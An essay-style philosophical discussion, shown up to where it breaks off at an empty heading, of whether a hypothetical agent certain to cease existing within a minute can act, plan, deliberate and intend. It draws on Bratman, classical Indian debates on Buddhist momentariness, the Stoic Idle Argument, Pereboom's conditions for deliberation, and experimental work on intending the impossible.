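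Korsgaard imagines a succession of agents in one body who need each other's cooperation, though she finds the picture misleading. Anomaly gives one reason why this cooperation doesn't work as a bargain. A later self has no reason to carry out an earlier self's plans if they go against its own interests, and it can't do anything for the earlier self in return for its help. Anomaly grants that planning involves presuming that someone identical to you, or at least highly continuous with you, will carry out the plan or benefit from it. That would limit the one-minute agent to plans for the rest of its minute. Parfit's view, as Bělohrad interprets it, may be less restrictive. On that view, if you intend to build a nuclear fusion machine, it doesn't matter whether you finish it yourself or your son finishes it by following your instructions.

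### What plans do for an agent

Michael Bratman's planning theory explains in more detail what a later self is needed for. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people use in further reasoning. Suppose a man decides in March to put on a play in June. The decision settles the question, so he can stop debating it. It also gives him new problems to solve, such as finding a hall, and rules out conflicting options, such as spending June abroad. In June, it guides what he does. According to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), planners are also subject to norms: they should keep their plans consistent and stable over time, and work out the means to their ends.

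The one-minute agent can use a plan in all of these ways. If it decides at the fifth second to free the stranger, it can stop weighing the switches, work out how to cross the room, ignore the left switch and let the decision guide its steps. Once the minute ends, its plans can no longer guide it or rule out options. But during the minute, it can still have to work out how to bring about something later. If it wants the stranger to get home tonight, it has to find a way to help now, such as shouting the time of the last train. The norm of stability applies for only a few seconds, but the other two norms apply as they would to anyone.

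Plans also help people work together, which doesn't always require the planner to survive. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, mentions cathedrals that took several generations to build. A mason who knew he would die before the roof went on could still share a plan for the whole building, because he could leave the rest to others. The one-minute agent could do something similar by telling a passer-by about the stranger.

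Bratman is describing agents like us, and he doesn't think every being with goals is a planner, so his account doesn't make planning a condition of acting. But he does think planning matters for self-governance, and he distinguishes governing yourself at a time from governing yourself over time. Governing yourself at a time requires your choice to be guided by a standpoint coherent enough to show where you stand. Governing yourself over time requires doing this at each relevant point, with your intentions at different times connected in the right way.

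Bratman distinguishes governing oneself at a time from governing oneself over time. He illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. The man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. He thinks the values on each side can't be compared, so both decisions express something he stands for. In Bratman's view, the man governs himself at each time, but switching reduces how far he governs himself over time. Bratman compares someone who sticks to a plan with people who act together, because the person's earlier and later intentions support each other and their details fit. He means this as a metaphor and holds that there is only one agent throughout.

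The one-minute agent can meet the standard for governing itself at a particular time. Governing itself over time requires more than one time, but the others can be in the past. Suppose the agent resolved years ago never to leave anyone trapped, and it keeps to this in its last minute. Its final choice is then the last part of a long stretch of self-governance. An agent that came into existence only a minute ago could govern itself over time for no more than a few seconds, so here the lack of a past may limit an agent more than the lack of a future.

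### Acting on earlier decisions

Some philosophers find it puzzling that anyone can act freely on an earlier decision. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, give the example of deciding at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch. If you get one at noon without reconsidering, your earlier self seems to be giving you orders, but if you make up your mind again at noon, you never really decided anything at breakfast.

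David Velleman and Sarah Paul try to solve this by arguing that decisions give us new reasons to follow through. On Paul's account, abandoning a decision gives you evidence that your decisions don't determine what you do, which makes it harder to rely on them when you need to. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that you would then eat the burrito partly to protect your ability to make decisions, although you chose it because it would be delicious. They also point out that giving someone a reason can coerce them, as when a robber demands your money or your life.

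Their own answer is that nobody is manipulating you, because you made the decision and you are the one acting on it. The case looks like manipulation only if we treat the person at breakfast as somebody else, and then she couldn't have formed an intention for you to act on. They add that every action takes time. If you walk to the library, your intention has to last until you get there, and normally you don't reconsider it at each corner. Going to lunch because of a decision you made at breakfast differs only in how long the intention has to last.

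If they are right, the length of an agent's plans makes no difference to the kind of autonomy it has. An agent that decides at the fifth second to press a switch at the fortieth acts on its own decision, just as you do when you carry out an earlier decision at lunch. It can resist temptation as you do, too. Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe someone who dives into a cold pool to retrieve a wedding ring and keeps repeating "must get the ring" to avoid thinking about giving up. The one-minute agent could cross the room in the same way, by refusing to think about the pleasure that tempts it.

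They give less support to the idea that an agent with no duration could act autonomously. Acting autonomously means being guided by your own judgments, and guidance takes time. So even someone who thinks each time-slice is a separate agent would have to explain autonomy by relations between earlier and later slices. This agrees with the more modest reading of Korsgaard, on which an agent has to last as long as its action.

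Nefsky and Tenenbaum disagree with Bratman about changes of mind. They imagine a customer who asks for a red shirt, then a blue one, then the red, and finally the blue. She is indecisive, but her view that the two shirts are equally good never changes. This seems right about shirts, but it is less clear that it settles the case of Sartre's young man, who has much more at stake on each side. For the one-minute agent, the main risk of going back and forth is running out of time before it presses anything.

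### The sense of running out of time

*Age and agency* (2012) defends the hypothesis that the sense of running out of time diminishes a person's capacity to "reauthor" herself (roughly, to revise who she is). Because the paper treats this capacity as constitutive of agency in its fullest form, it concludes that this sense weakens agency.

The claim that agency in its fullest form includes reauthoring rests on its intuitive appeal and on how much it would explain. The paper bases its claims about running out of time on existing reflections on old age and on empirical research. Evidence about old age is relevant because many old people feel that time is short, but it is indirect evidence about the one-minute agent. Most old people have far more than a minute left, and age changes much more than their sense of time. Romaioli notes that a negative view of ageing often limits older people's ability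 to adapt. Someone who has absorbed that view might stop trying to change even if she expected to live for another thirty years. A better test would compare young people who have a terminal illness with healthy people of the same age.

In *On Old Age*, Symons and Savulescu (2026) distinguish later life from the end of life and describe later life as an open domain of possibility and achievement. They think people need social networks to support their agency at this stage. If so, some of the loss of agency in old age may come from isolation rather than a shortage of time.

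Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns the sense of running out of time. The man under the falling roof had no such sense, so the hypothesis gives no reason to think his agency was weaker. The one-minute agent does know that its time is short, and it may well find it harder to change. Suppose it has been selfish all its life and now presses the right switch. Korsgaard thinks a person can remain the same through drastic changes if she brings them about herself, so this could be the start of a new character. But one generous act is weak evidence of a generous character, and the agent has no time to confirm the change by acting on it again. This limits what the agent can make of itself, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to act, because weakened agency is still agency and pressing a switch for a reason doesn't require becoming a different person.

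## The Indian debate on whether anything momentary can act

Korsgaard calls a momentary agent unintelligible. In classical India, many Buddhist philosophers held that everything that exists lasts only a moment, so they had to explain how anyone ever does anything. Their critics included the Nyaya school, known for its logic, and the Mimamsa school, devoted to interpreting the Vedic scriptures. Both believed in a lasting soul. One of their objections concerns an agent that knows it is about to perish, a case very close to the one-minute agent.

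### A person as a series of moments

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Momentariness, Buddhist doctrine of* explains that the doctrine is about how things exist in time, and divides those things, rather than time itself, into moments. In the fourth or fifth century, Vasubandhu applied the doctrine to persons in the ninth chapter of his *Abhidharmakosa*. Stcherbatsky's *The Soul theory of the Buddhists* (1919) translates the chapter as a dialogue between Vasubandhu and a series of opponents.

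Vasubandhu says that when a man called Devadatta walks down the road, there is an unbroken series of momentary events, each in a new place, and people mistake the series for one thing that moves. He compares this to carrying a lamp across a room, where new flames keep appearing in new places and we say that the light has moved. Parfit has a similar modern view, that a person consists of connected physical and mental events.

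Vasubandhu holds that "agent" just means "cause". We say that a bell resounds, although all that happens is that each moment of sound produces the next. In human action, he says, a memory evokes an inclination, which leads to a searching state of mind. A feeling of effort follows and releases the energy that moves the body. He sees no role for a soul in this process.

No single moment could go through all these steps, so a moment isn't an agent in the sense of a being that can act for reasons. It is much briefer than even Ferrero's momentary agents, which last long enough to bend a finger. If anything here acts for reasons, it is a stretch of the series, possibly a short one. The one-minute agent can remember the stranger, want him out, consider the switches, make an effort and press within a few seconds.

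One of Vasubandhu's opponents, from the Vaisesika school, a close ally of Nyaya, insists that an agent must have free will. Vasubandhu replies that thought directs the body and speech but has its own causes, so nothing is free in that sense. He calls the principal cause of an event its agent. This standard is low enough that a seed could meet it, but having little time left doesn't make it harder for an agent to meet.

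### Why existing things would have to be momentary

The best-known argument for momentariness is associated with Dharmakirti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories about causation are important throughout his work and are probably largely his own. In the eighth century, Santaraksita gave a version of the argument in the *Tattvasangraha*, a long verse work. The argument runs roughly as follows.

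1. Whatever exists can bring something about.
2. A permanent thing can't bring about its effects one after another, and it can't bring them all about at once.
3. So a permanent thing can't bring about anything, and doesn't exist.

Suppose a grain of corn lies in a barn all winter and sprouts in spring. If the same grain with the same power was there all along, it should have sprouted in December, unless it needed soil and water. If soil and water don't change the grain, it is hard to see how they help, and if they do change it, the Buddhist will say that what sprouts is no longer the thing that lay in the barn. Vasubandhu similarly claims that corn is strictly a seed only in the state of decomposition just before the sprout appears. It doesn't help to say that a lasting cause produces all its effects at once, because, as the *Tattva Sangraha* points out, a cause that kept its power afterwards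 ought to produce the same effects all over again.

Stcherbatsky also quotes a verse by Dharmakirti that applies the idea to the soul. Sun and rain affect our skin but not eternal space. If the soul is like skin, it isn't eternal, and if it is like space, it has no effects.

If this argument works, it reverses the argument from agency. A self that stayed exactly the same could never start to press a switch, so only things that don't last could act.

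The Nyaya philosopher Udayana attacked the notion of ability that the argument relies on. *The Introductory Part of Udayana's Critique of the Buddhist Doctrine of Momentariness* translates the passage in which he asks what "ability to produce" means. It might mean actually being one of the causes at work, but then the Buddhist has assumed what he was supposed to prove. Or it might mean being capable by nature, in which case a grain can be able to sprout all winter without sprouting, just as a doctor is able to treat patients while she is asleep. This second sense seems to be the ordinary one, and it creates a problem for the argument. The Buddhist can still say that water changes the grain, but most people would describe that as one grain swelling rather than a new grain replacing an old one.

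The doctrine may therefore be false. Whether momentary things could act still matters, because if they could, the one-minute agent's short life would be little obstacle to its acting.

### Whether a moment has time to cause anything

In his chapter on actions and their results, Santaraksita argues mainly against Kumarila, a Mimamsa philosopher. He sets out his opponents' objections at length before answering them. Jha (1937), in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]*, translates the chapter with Kamalasila's explanations.

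Jha's translation gives an objection from Kumarila's standpoint that a momentary thing can't ever cause anything. It can't do so before it exists or after it has gone, and it doesn't last until the effect arrives. The Nyaya philosopher Jayanta adds that a cause has to carry out some operation, which takes longer than a moment. *Indian Logic Part 03* reports his further point that one thing can follow another by accident, so succession alone isn't causation.

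Buddhists answer that a cause only has to exist just before its effect. As Krishnamacharya summarizes the view in *Tattvasangraha 01*, a moment of consciousness produces the next one, which is shaped by what the first one did, and the first needn't still exist when the next arrives. To rule out accidents, Santaraksita says that causal powers are restricted. In Jha's translation, he compares the mind to a seed, which has the power to produce its own kind of sprout even though it has no soul. Kamalasila says in his commentary that, in the same way, seeing a colour leads to remembering it, and putting something away leads to looking for it later.

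This answers Jayanta's demand for an operation better than it answers his point about accidents. If a moment of sound can produce the next just by occurring, it may have no further operation to carry out. But saying that a seed has a restricted power to produce a sprout doesn't explain how anyone could know that it does. Krishnamacharya lists a related objection, that nobody lasts long enough to observe both the cause and the effect. Santaraksita sees how much depends on causation. In a verse from *Relation Between Actions and Their Results*, he tells those who believe that actions have results to concentrate on proving it, and those who don't to concentrate on refuting it.

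Mookerjee (1935), in *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux*, describes how Yogasena, apparently a Buddhist himself, attacked the theory of momentariness for failing to explain causation. More recently, *Can Flux Bring About Flux?* identified problems in the Buddhist replies and proposed ways to save the doctrine.

Most of this debate does not apply to the one-minute agent. It exists for the whole time it takes to press a switch, so it can carry out an operation if causes must do so. If the switch opens a door that takes ninety seconds to open, the agent ceases to exist before the door is fully open, but the motor is still there to finish opening it.

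### Lost deeds and unearned results

The most famous objection concerns karma, the principle that good and bad deeds bring their doer happiness or suffering, perhaps in a later life. Suppose Devadatta gives alms today and enjoys the reward in ten years. If he is a series of moments, the moment that gave the alms never gets the reward, which goes instead to a later moment that didn't give them. Kamalasila, explaining the objection, says that no such situation occurs among people or in the scriptures.

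The problem extends beyond karma. Kamalasila's list of things that momentariness seems to make impossible includes remembering, wanting one thing because you have seen another, and looking for something you put away. Each involves one act at an earlier moment and another at a later moment, and we normally assume that the same person did both.

Santaraksita replies that a deed would be lost only if a cause had no effect, and a result would be unearned only if it had no cause. Neither happens in an orderly series. These definitions are rather convenient, because his opponents complained that the reward goes to the wrong recipient, and they could still say this while granting that the reward has a cause.

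Vasubandhu explains in more detail how a deed can affect a much later moment. A seed leads to a sprout, a stem, leaves and finally a flower, which produces the fruit because it has taken on a capacity that began with the seed. The fruit therefore comes neither directly from the seed nor from a seed that no longer exists. A deed likewise starts a series of changes, and the last of them produces the reward. After that, the deed produces nothing more. Vasubandhu illustrates this with a citron tree whose flowers have been dyed red. Its fruit is pink, but the seeds of that fruit produce ordinary yellow citrons.

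Kamalasila also compares deeds to red dye, but to show that the capacities created by earlier deeds continue in the chain until they produce their results. His example is seeds soaked in dye. Yet when Kumarila objects that on the Buddhist view an act perishes completely and its result is completely new, the *Tattvasangraha* accepts this, and Kamalasila adds that not the slightest trace of anything continues. The two remarks are consistent only if a capacity "continues" by being copied at each step in the chain, as a rumour is copied from person to person.

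So the reply depends on the later moment belonging to the same series. According to a verse of the *Bodhicaryavatara*, a Buddhist poem, the doer of a deed can be said to reap its fruit only within a single mental stream (in the version on the Tsadra Foundation's website). Anyone who believes in time-slices will also have to ask whether belonging to the same stream is enough to make the later moment deserve the reward.

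The Buddhists also argue that an eternal soul would not solve the problem. Santaraksita says that such a soul can neither do a deed nor experience the result, because nothing can affect it, and that if something did affect it, it wouldn't be eternal. Vasubandhu compares the soul to the magic words that a quack mutters while ordinary medicine cures the patient.

This works well against a soul that never changes. It is less effective against a soul that lasts through changes, and the *Tattvasangraha* quotes an opponent who seems to defend such a soul. He says that if the soul perished completely, deeds would be lost, but if it always stayed the same, it couldn't feel pleasure or pain. To refute him, Santaraksita needs the principle that a thing that changes has been replaced by another thing, the same principle that caused trouble with the grain of corn.

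### An agent that knows it will perish

Another of the opponents' arguments comes closest to the case of the one-minute agent. If the Buddhists are right, an intelligent person would know that she is going to perish immediately and that any result of her act would go to someone else, so she wouldn't do anything, good or bad, for the sake of its result. The opponents intend this as an objection to the Buddhists, since intelligent people obviously do act for the sake of results.

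Santaraksita gives one answer for ordinary people and another for those who understand the truth. Ordinary people don't notice the separate moments. They think of the whole series as one thing, expect to be happy later, and act on that expectation. Vasubandhu gives a similar answer when his opponent asks why anyone would act if there is no self. He says people act because they think "I will be happy" or "I shall escape misfortune", and that "I" really refers to the series.

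This answer isn't much use to the one-minute agent. It can think of its minute as a single life and press the left switch for pleasure that arrives a second later. But it can't hope to enjoy anything next week, however unified it thinks its chain is, because the chain is about to end.

The answer for those who understand the truth is more helpful. People who know that everything is momentary, and who care about the welfare of others, still do good deeds because they understand that generosity and sympathy have good effects later in the causal chain. Kamalasila mentions benefits to the doer as well as to others, and the one-minute agent would not receive any. But it can still press the right switch because it wants the stranger to be free, and that reason doesn't require the agent to exist afterward.

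The opponents' argument therefore depends on the assumption that a sensible agent acts only for results that it will receive itself. In Krishnamacharya's summary, the explicit assumption is that nobody would act if she knew for certain that others would enjoy the result. The woman who plants an oak for her grandchildren and anyone who makes a will are counterexamples. Even if the assumption were true, the one-minute agent could still choose between the switches for the pleasure.

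### When no later moment follows

Vasubandhu would probably have doubted that the one-minute agent's series ends. He thinks the last moment of consciousness in one life produces the first moment of another, except in those who reach final release, whose series stops.

Santaraksita discusses a case of this kind in *The Tattvasangraha [with commentary]*. A materialist argues that nobody's dying consciousness produces another, and cites the arhat, a person free of the passions that lead to rebirth, whose dying consciousness is supposed to be the last. Santaraksita replies that the materialist has no right to rely on this example, because he doesn't accept the authority of the doctrine it comes from. That may be a fair reply to a materialist, but it leaves open what to say about a series that does end.

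For such a series, the objection about lost deeds is partly right. The one-minute agent will receive nothing for the rescue after its minute is up, and the stranger gets his freedom without having done anything to earn it. Vasubandhu's flower example doesn't answer this, since no later stage of the agent's own series exists to bear the fruit. This would be a serious injustice in a theory of karma, but it is much less worrying in a rescue, because people often help strangers who did nothing to earn it and whom they will never see again. By Santaraksita's definition, the deed isn't lost, because it has the effect of opening the door.

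The end of a series raises another problem for Dharmakirti's claim that whatever exists can bring something about. Suppose the agent's last moment had no effects. If existing requires actually having effects, that moment didn't exist. But then the moment before it, if its only effect was to produce the last one, didn't exist either, and the same reasoning could apply to every earlier moment in the minute. A Buddhist could reply that the last moment had the power to produce another but didn't produce one. But that would concede Udayana's point, because the grain in the barn could then have an unused power all winter.

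A better answer is that the last moment has effects outside its own series. If the agent spends that moment shouting directions, the stranger may hear them. Even if the agent spends it enjoying itself, it probably disturbs the air a little. That would be enough for the moment to exist by Dharmakirti's standard, which doesn't require that anyone have a reason to care about the effect.

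## Deliberating and intending when one's end is certain

Santaraksita's opponents assumed that an intelligent person who knew she was about to perish would do nothing. Greek and Roman philosophers discussed a similar argument about people whose future is fated. That argument is relevant to the one-minute agent because she, unlike the man under the falling roof, knows what is coming. A defender of the argument from agency now has to show that this knowledge prevents her from deliberating or intending anything.

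### The Idle Argument

In *de Fato* (44 BC), Cicero applies the argument to someone who is ill. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) explains that this became known as the "idle argument" because anyone it persuaded might give up trying to do anything.

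The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate, so he needed a reply. In a passage of Cicero that Ferreira discusses, Chrysippus distinguishes simple events from joined ones. It may be fated that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does, which makes his death on that day a simple event. But if it is fated that Oedipus will be born to Laius, we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". The birth is a joined event, fated only together with the act that leads to it. A patient's recovery may likewise be fated only together with the doctor's visit.

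According to Ferreira, to show that calling the doctor makes no difference, the argument must rule out the possibility that you will recover if you call and won't if you don't. Fate doesn't rule this out, because the doctor may be the means by which you are fated to recover.

Chrysippus's example of a simple event is a death on a fixed day, and the one-minute agent's end is simple in the same way. The agent ceases to exist whichever switch it presses, so choosing a switch in the hope of surviving would be pointless. But the stranger gets out if the agent presses the right-hand switch and stays trapped otherwise. Socrates could likewise choose whether to spend the day of his death arguing with his friends, even though the date was settled. Someone who thinks "I'm finished anyway, so it makes no difference what I do" treats every outcome as fixed because one of them is.

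Cicero also notes that it was always true that Epicurus would die at seventy-two, in the year when Pytharatus held office in Athens. He denies that this truth alone shows that causes had fixed the death in advance. So a true prediction of someone's end needn't undermine their choices. The one-minute agent is worse off because something does make its end inevitable, but that cause may not influence which switch it presses.

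A cause that fixed the choice as well as the end would be a more serious threat. Cicero reports that Carneades, a sceptical critic of the Stoics, found the Idle Argument careless and preferred to argue that if everything happens through earlier causes, necessity binds everything together and nothing is in our power. Carneades thought that some things are in our power, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate. If necessity does govern everything, it applies to the woman planting her oak as much as to the one-minute agent. But philosophers who ask whether a person can deliberate while believing that everything is necessary have had to say what deliberation requires, and their answers help with an agent that is certain only of its end.

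### Openness and efficacy

Derk Pereboom defines deliberation as an active mental process that aims to figure out what to do from among incompatible alternatives. It can include weighing reasons but needn't. In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, Caruso (2020) adopts this definition and defends Pereboom's two conditions for deliberating rationally, one about openness and one about efficacy.

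The conditions develop an earlier account by Tomis Kapitan. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986), Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path to think. The hiker takes it for granted that he will go left if, and only if, he chooses to. Kapitan calls this the presumption of efficacy.

That presumption isn't enough, as another of Kapitan's examples shows. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but she dislikes the taste and it would give her a horrible rash. If she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, she can't deliberate about it, even though choosing it would still be effective. So Kapitan adds a presumption of contingency, that nothing the agent believes settles whether she will take the option. The hiker can satisfy this even if he thinks that past events have already determined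 his path, because he doesn't know which path that is.

Under Pereboom's openness condition, you can deliberate about an option only if you are certain neither that you will take it nor that you won't, and you don't believe that taking it conflicts with something you regard as settled. Under his efficacy condition, for each option, you must also believe that if your deliberation led you to judge it best, then under normal conditions you would take it on the basis of that deliberation.

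Dana Nelkin thinks rational deliberators must see their deliberation as what explains why they do one thing rather than another. If you study a menu and order an appetizer, your deliberation should explain why you didn't order a salad. In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen compares this condition with Pereboom's related one.

### The room with a locked door

Peter van Inwagen devised the best-known test of these conditions. In it, you are in a room with two doors. You believe one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but you have no idea which is which. It seems you can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin observes that you can still deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle.

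You don't know which door you will leave by, so you meet the openness condition. Pereboom says you don't meet the efficacy condition. You know that one of the doors won't open, so you don't believe that you would leave by whichever door you judged best.

This is supposed to help determinists, who believe that all but one of their options are closed, which makes every decision look like the room with two doors. Pereboom answers that a determinist choosing a shirt can still believe that she would wear the blue one if she judged it best, or the white one if she judged that best. Her judgment makes a difference to which shirt she wears, while nothing you decide in the room changes which door is locked.

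Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, objects that Pereboom can't explain the relevant difference between a scenario in which deliberating would be irrational and one in which Pereboom's side considers it appropriate. If Widerker is right, an agent could meet both conditions and still be unable to deliberate rationally.

Cohen's objection has the same aim, and his example closely resembles the one-minute agent. Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to send the money to Oxfam. She has debts, but she knows that the money would help people who are much worse off. She also believes that whichever button she presses, it will be because someone has manipulated her into pressing it. Cohen thinks that Betty satisfies Pereboom's conditions but can't rationally deliberate, while Caruso replies that she can.

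These objections matter less for the one-minute agent than for Betty or a determinist. It needn't believe that which switch it will press is already settled, only that what happens to it afterwards is. If it is also a determinist, it faces the determinist's problem, but it would face that problem even with fifty years to live.

In *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Neil Levy rejects the usual requirement that you must believe an act is possible in order to deliberate about whether to perform it. It is safer to assume that he is wrong, since the one-minute agent then has to meet a stricter condition to deliberate.

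### What the one-minute agent can deliberate about

Suppose the agent is certain that it will cease to exist in sixty seconds. Pressing either the left or the right switch is consistent with that, and the agent isn't certain which it will press. It also believes that it would press whichever switch it judged best. It therefore meets both conditions and can rationally deliberate about the switches.

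The agent can't rationally deliberate about whether to visit the stranger next week, because it believes that the visit conflicts with something settled. Nor can it deliberate about whether to cease to exist. In this second case, it resembles a soldier in an example by Richard Taylor, which Cohen also discusses. The soldier knows that he will have to obey the day's order about carrying arms, but he hasn't seen the order yet. He can wonder whether he will be armed today, but his deliberation has no influence on whether he will be. The agent has nothing to wonder about, since it knows what will happen.

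The efficacy condition doesn't require the agent to exist when the results occur. Suppose the door takes ninety seconds to open, and the agent will have ceased to exist by then. The agent can still believe that if it judged the rescue best, it would press the switch and the stranger would get out. Its deliberation would then explain why the stranger is free rather than trapped, which is the kind of explanation Nelkin wants.

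A shortage of time does affect the agent in another way. Kapitan's hiker can stand at the fork all afternoon and still take either path. If the one-minute agent needs ten seconds to cross the room to the switch on the right, it can no longer carry out the rescue after fifty seconds of thought. From then on, it can't believe that judging the rescue best would lead to the rescue. It can still press the switch on the left, if that one is under its hand, until time runs out for that too. So it has a strong reason to deliberate quickly, and little time to consider how quickly.

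### A choice with no effect

The efficacy condition seems to pose a bigger problem for an agent whose choice has no effect at all, but "no effect" could mean several things. Suppose someone has cut the wires behind both switches and the agent knows this. It can't deliberate about whether to free the stranger, just as you can't deliberate about which door to leave by in van Inwagen's room. But it can deliberate about which dead switch to press, since its hand will still go where it decides. This is like deciding which handle to jiggle, except that jiggling a handle might open a door. If the agent has no reason to prefer either switch, it can only pick one, as with Ullmann-Margalit's identical candies. Under Pereboom's definition, this is still deliberation if the agent is actively figuring out what to do, because the definition doesn't require weighing reasons.

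Now suppose the agent is also paralysed. It can't press anything, but it can decide whether to spend the minute remembering a friend or working out a chess problem. If it believes its judgment would direct its attention, it satisfies the efficacy condition for those options. The options differ in how the minute goes for the agent, even though neither changes anything outside the agent.

The hardest case is an agent whose judgments don't influence even its own thoughts. If it knows this, it doesn't meet the efficacy condition for any option and can't rationally deliberate about anything. If it doesn't know, it can still deliberate rationally, because both conditions concern what the agent believes, but it deliberates in vain. A traveller in a room with two locked doors is in the same position if she thinks both are open.

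So an agent that is certain of its own end can still rationally deliberate, unless it is also certain that it is powerless. The two certainties are easy to confuse because death eventually makes everyone powerless, but the one-minute agent deliberates before its minute is over, while it can still act.

### Whether intending requires believing

Deliberation normally ends in an intention, and the agent's beliefs might cause more trouble for intending. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that you will do it. In an example they borrow from Anscombe, you might say "I am going to fail this exam" as a prediction, because you haven't studied, or as a statement of intention, because you want to impress someone by failing. Both statements express beliefs about what will happen, but you hold the second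 belief because you see failing as worthwhile and it is up to you whether you fail.

This distinction fits the one-minute agent well. The agent believes on evidence that it will cease to exist, and it believes that it will press the right switch because it thinks the stranger should go free. It intends to press the switch and merely foresees its own end. The two do not conflict, so on this theory an agent certain of its end can intend a great deal.

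The theory is less permissive about intentions that the agent won't live to carry out. Marušić and Schwenkler allow you to go on intending something difficult, because you can respond to evidence of difficulty by trying harder. But evidence that you can't do it at all rationally requires you to weaken or revise the belief that you will. If intending to build a house is believing that you will build it, the one-minute agent can't intend this without believing something it knows to be false.

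One might reply that the agent could have a conditional intention. Following Ferrero, Marušić and Schwenkler give many intentions a hidden structure:

x intends to [PRE P₁, P₂ … Pₘ] (φ IF C₁, C₂ … Cₙ).

Here x is the agent and φ is the action it intends. The Ps are preconditions, without which the agent can't φ, and the Cs are conditions without which it would choose not to. When Petra intends to fly to Paris, one precondition is that the airline isn't on strike. She may also intend to go only on the condition that she doesn't have the flu. If the one-minute agent suspects that it might vanish early, it can intend to [PRE it still exists when it reaches the right switch] (press it IF the stranger is still inside).

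This works when the agent isn't sure whether the precondition will hold, but it works badly for building a house, because the agent is sure that it won't exist long enough. It may still believe that it would build the house if it had the time, but it can't act on that belief in the next minute. Marušić and Schwenkler point out that while Petra is worried about a strike, she won't make hotel bookings she can't cancel. An agent certain that it won't exist tomorrow has no reason to make even bookings it can cancel. It seems more accurate to say that the agent wishes it could build a house.

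Other philosophers require less than the belief that you will do what you intend. *Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2021) mentions Robert Audi's view that you must believe you will probably do it, and Alfred Mele's weaker view that you must not believe you probably won't. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of vanishing on its way to the right switch, it fails Audi's test for intending to press it but passes Mele's. Neither view allows the agent to intend to finish a house, because it is certain that it will vanish first.

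### Ludwig's case for intending the impossible

Kirk Ludwig thinks all these restrictions are mistaken. In an example from *Impossible doings* (1992), a man's car has broken down and is blocking his neighbour's. The man believes the battery is dead and the car can't start, but he tries to start it because the neighbour is angry. Ludwig thinks the man intends to start the car while believing he can't. Buckwalter and colleagues compare this with a case of Anscombe's, in which someone is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture but is still determined not to.

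The torture case is more persuasive than the car case. A man who turns the key to calm his neighbour down clearly intends to look as though he is doing his best, and he can carry out that intention. It isn't clear that he also needs an intention to start the engine. The prisoner isn't acting for an audience, and "he intends to hold out" describes him better than "he intends to look as though he is holding out". But a defender of the belief condition could say that the prisoner intends to resist for as long as he can, which he believes he will do.

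Fred Adams raised a more general objection. If you can intend what you think impossible, something has to make your action an attempt at that particular thing. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, illustrates the problem by saying it seems he could try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing the paper's abstract. Adams concludes that you can't try to do what you believe to be impossible, but Ludwig rejects this conclusion.

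One possible answer to Adams is that the action must at least be a way of starting what the agent intends to do. Laying a brick is a way of starting to build a house, but typing an abstract isn't a way of starting to fly. If this is enough, the one-minute agent could lay a brick in an attempt to build a house that it knows it will never finish. This leaves open whether the attempt would be rational, because Ludwig's thesis is only that people can have such intentions, and people can have irrational intentions.

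The belief condition also seems too strict when other people are involved. In *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, Núñez (2019) argues that you can intend the actions of others even when you believe that you don't control them. If he is right, the one-minute agent can intend that a passer-by pull the jammed door open after the agent is gone, without believing that it will be there or that it controls the passer-by.

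### The "Impossible Intentions" experiments

Buckwalter and colleagues tested what people who aren't philosophers think about these cases. In their first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five short stories. In one, Arnold, a captured soldier, is about to be tortured. Half of that story's readers read that he believes it is impossible to withstand the torture, and he says, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." The others read that he believes it is possible. The remaining stories were about a lifeguard, a heroin addict, a physicist trying to solve a proof, and a man with a broken-down car.

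Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average agreement that the character intended to do the task was 6.32 when the character thought it possible and 5.25 when the character thought it impossible, still well above the midpoint of 4. Participants had noticed what the character believed, since their average agreement that the character thought the task impossible was 5.45 when the character did and 2.58 otherwise.

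Participants may simply have been repeating what the character said. To address this, the second experiment used the story of Sabrina, the physicist, and made people choose between two answers. Some chose between "does intend" and "does not intend", and others between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". The third experiment used the latter pair again but added a sentence in which Sabrina cancels all her other work and puts all her time and resources into the proof. Excluding people who misremembered what Sabrina believed left 290 participants in the second experiment and 140 in the third.

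| Experiment and answers offered | Said she intends it when she thinks it impossible | Said she intends it when she thinks it possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Second: does or does not intend** | 62 of 66 (94%) | 77 of 77 (100%) |
| **Second: actually intends or only tells herself so** | 32 of 69 (46%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| **Third: the same answers, but she drops her other work** | 49 of 60 (82%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |

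Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that, on the ordinary concept of intention, you can intend to do something you believe is impossible. The fall to 46% is an important qualification. When participants could say that Sabrina was deceiving herself, about half did, and only strong evidence from her behaviour changed this.

The participants had to say that the physicist believes the proof is impossible, but they may have thought she still held out some hope, since she cancels all her other work to solve it. Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get people to accept that something in a story is completely impossible. They also say that their results don't establish whether such intentions are rational.

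The stories also differ from the one-minute agent's situation in why the attempt fails. If Sabrina fails, it is because the proof can't be solved, and she can spend years finding that out. An agent that starts a house with a minute left fails because it runs out of time. Nobody has asked participants in these experiments about such an agent, and they might judge it differently because it can't show its commitment by giving up everything else for years.

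### Unfinished action

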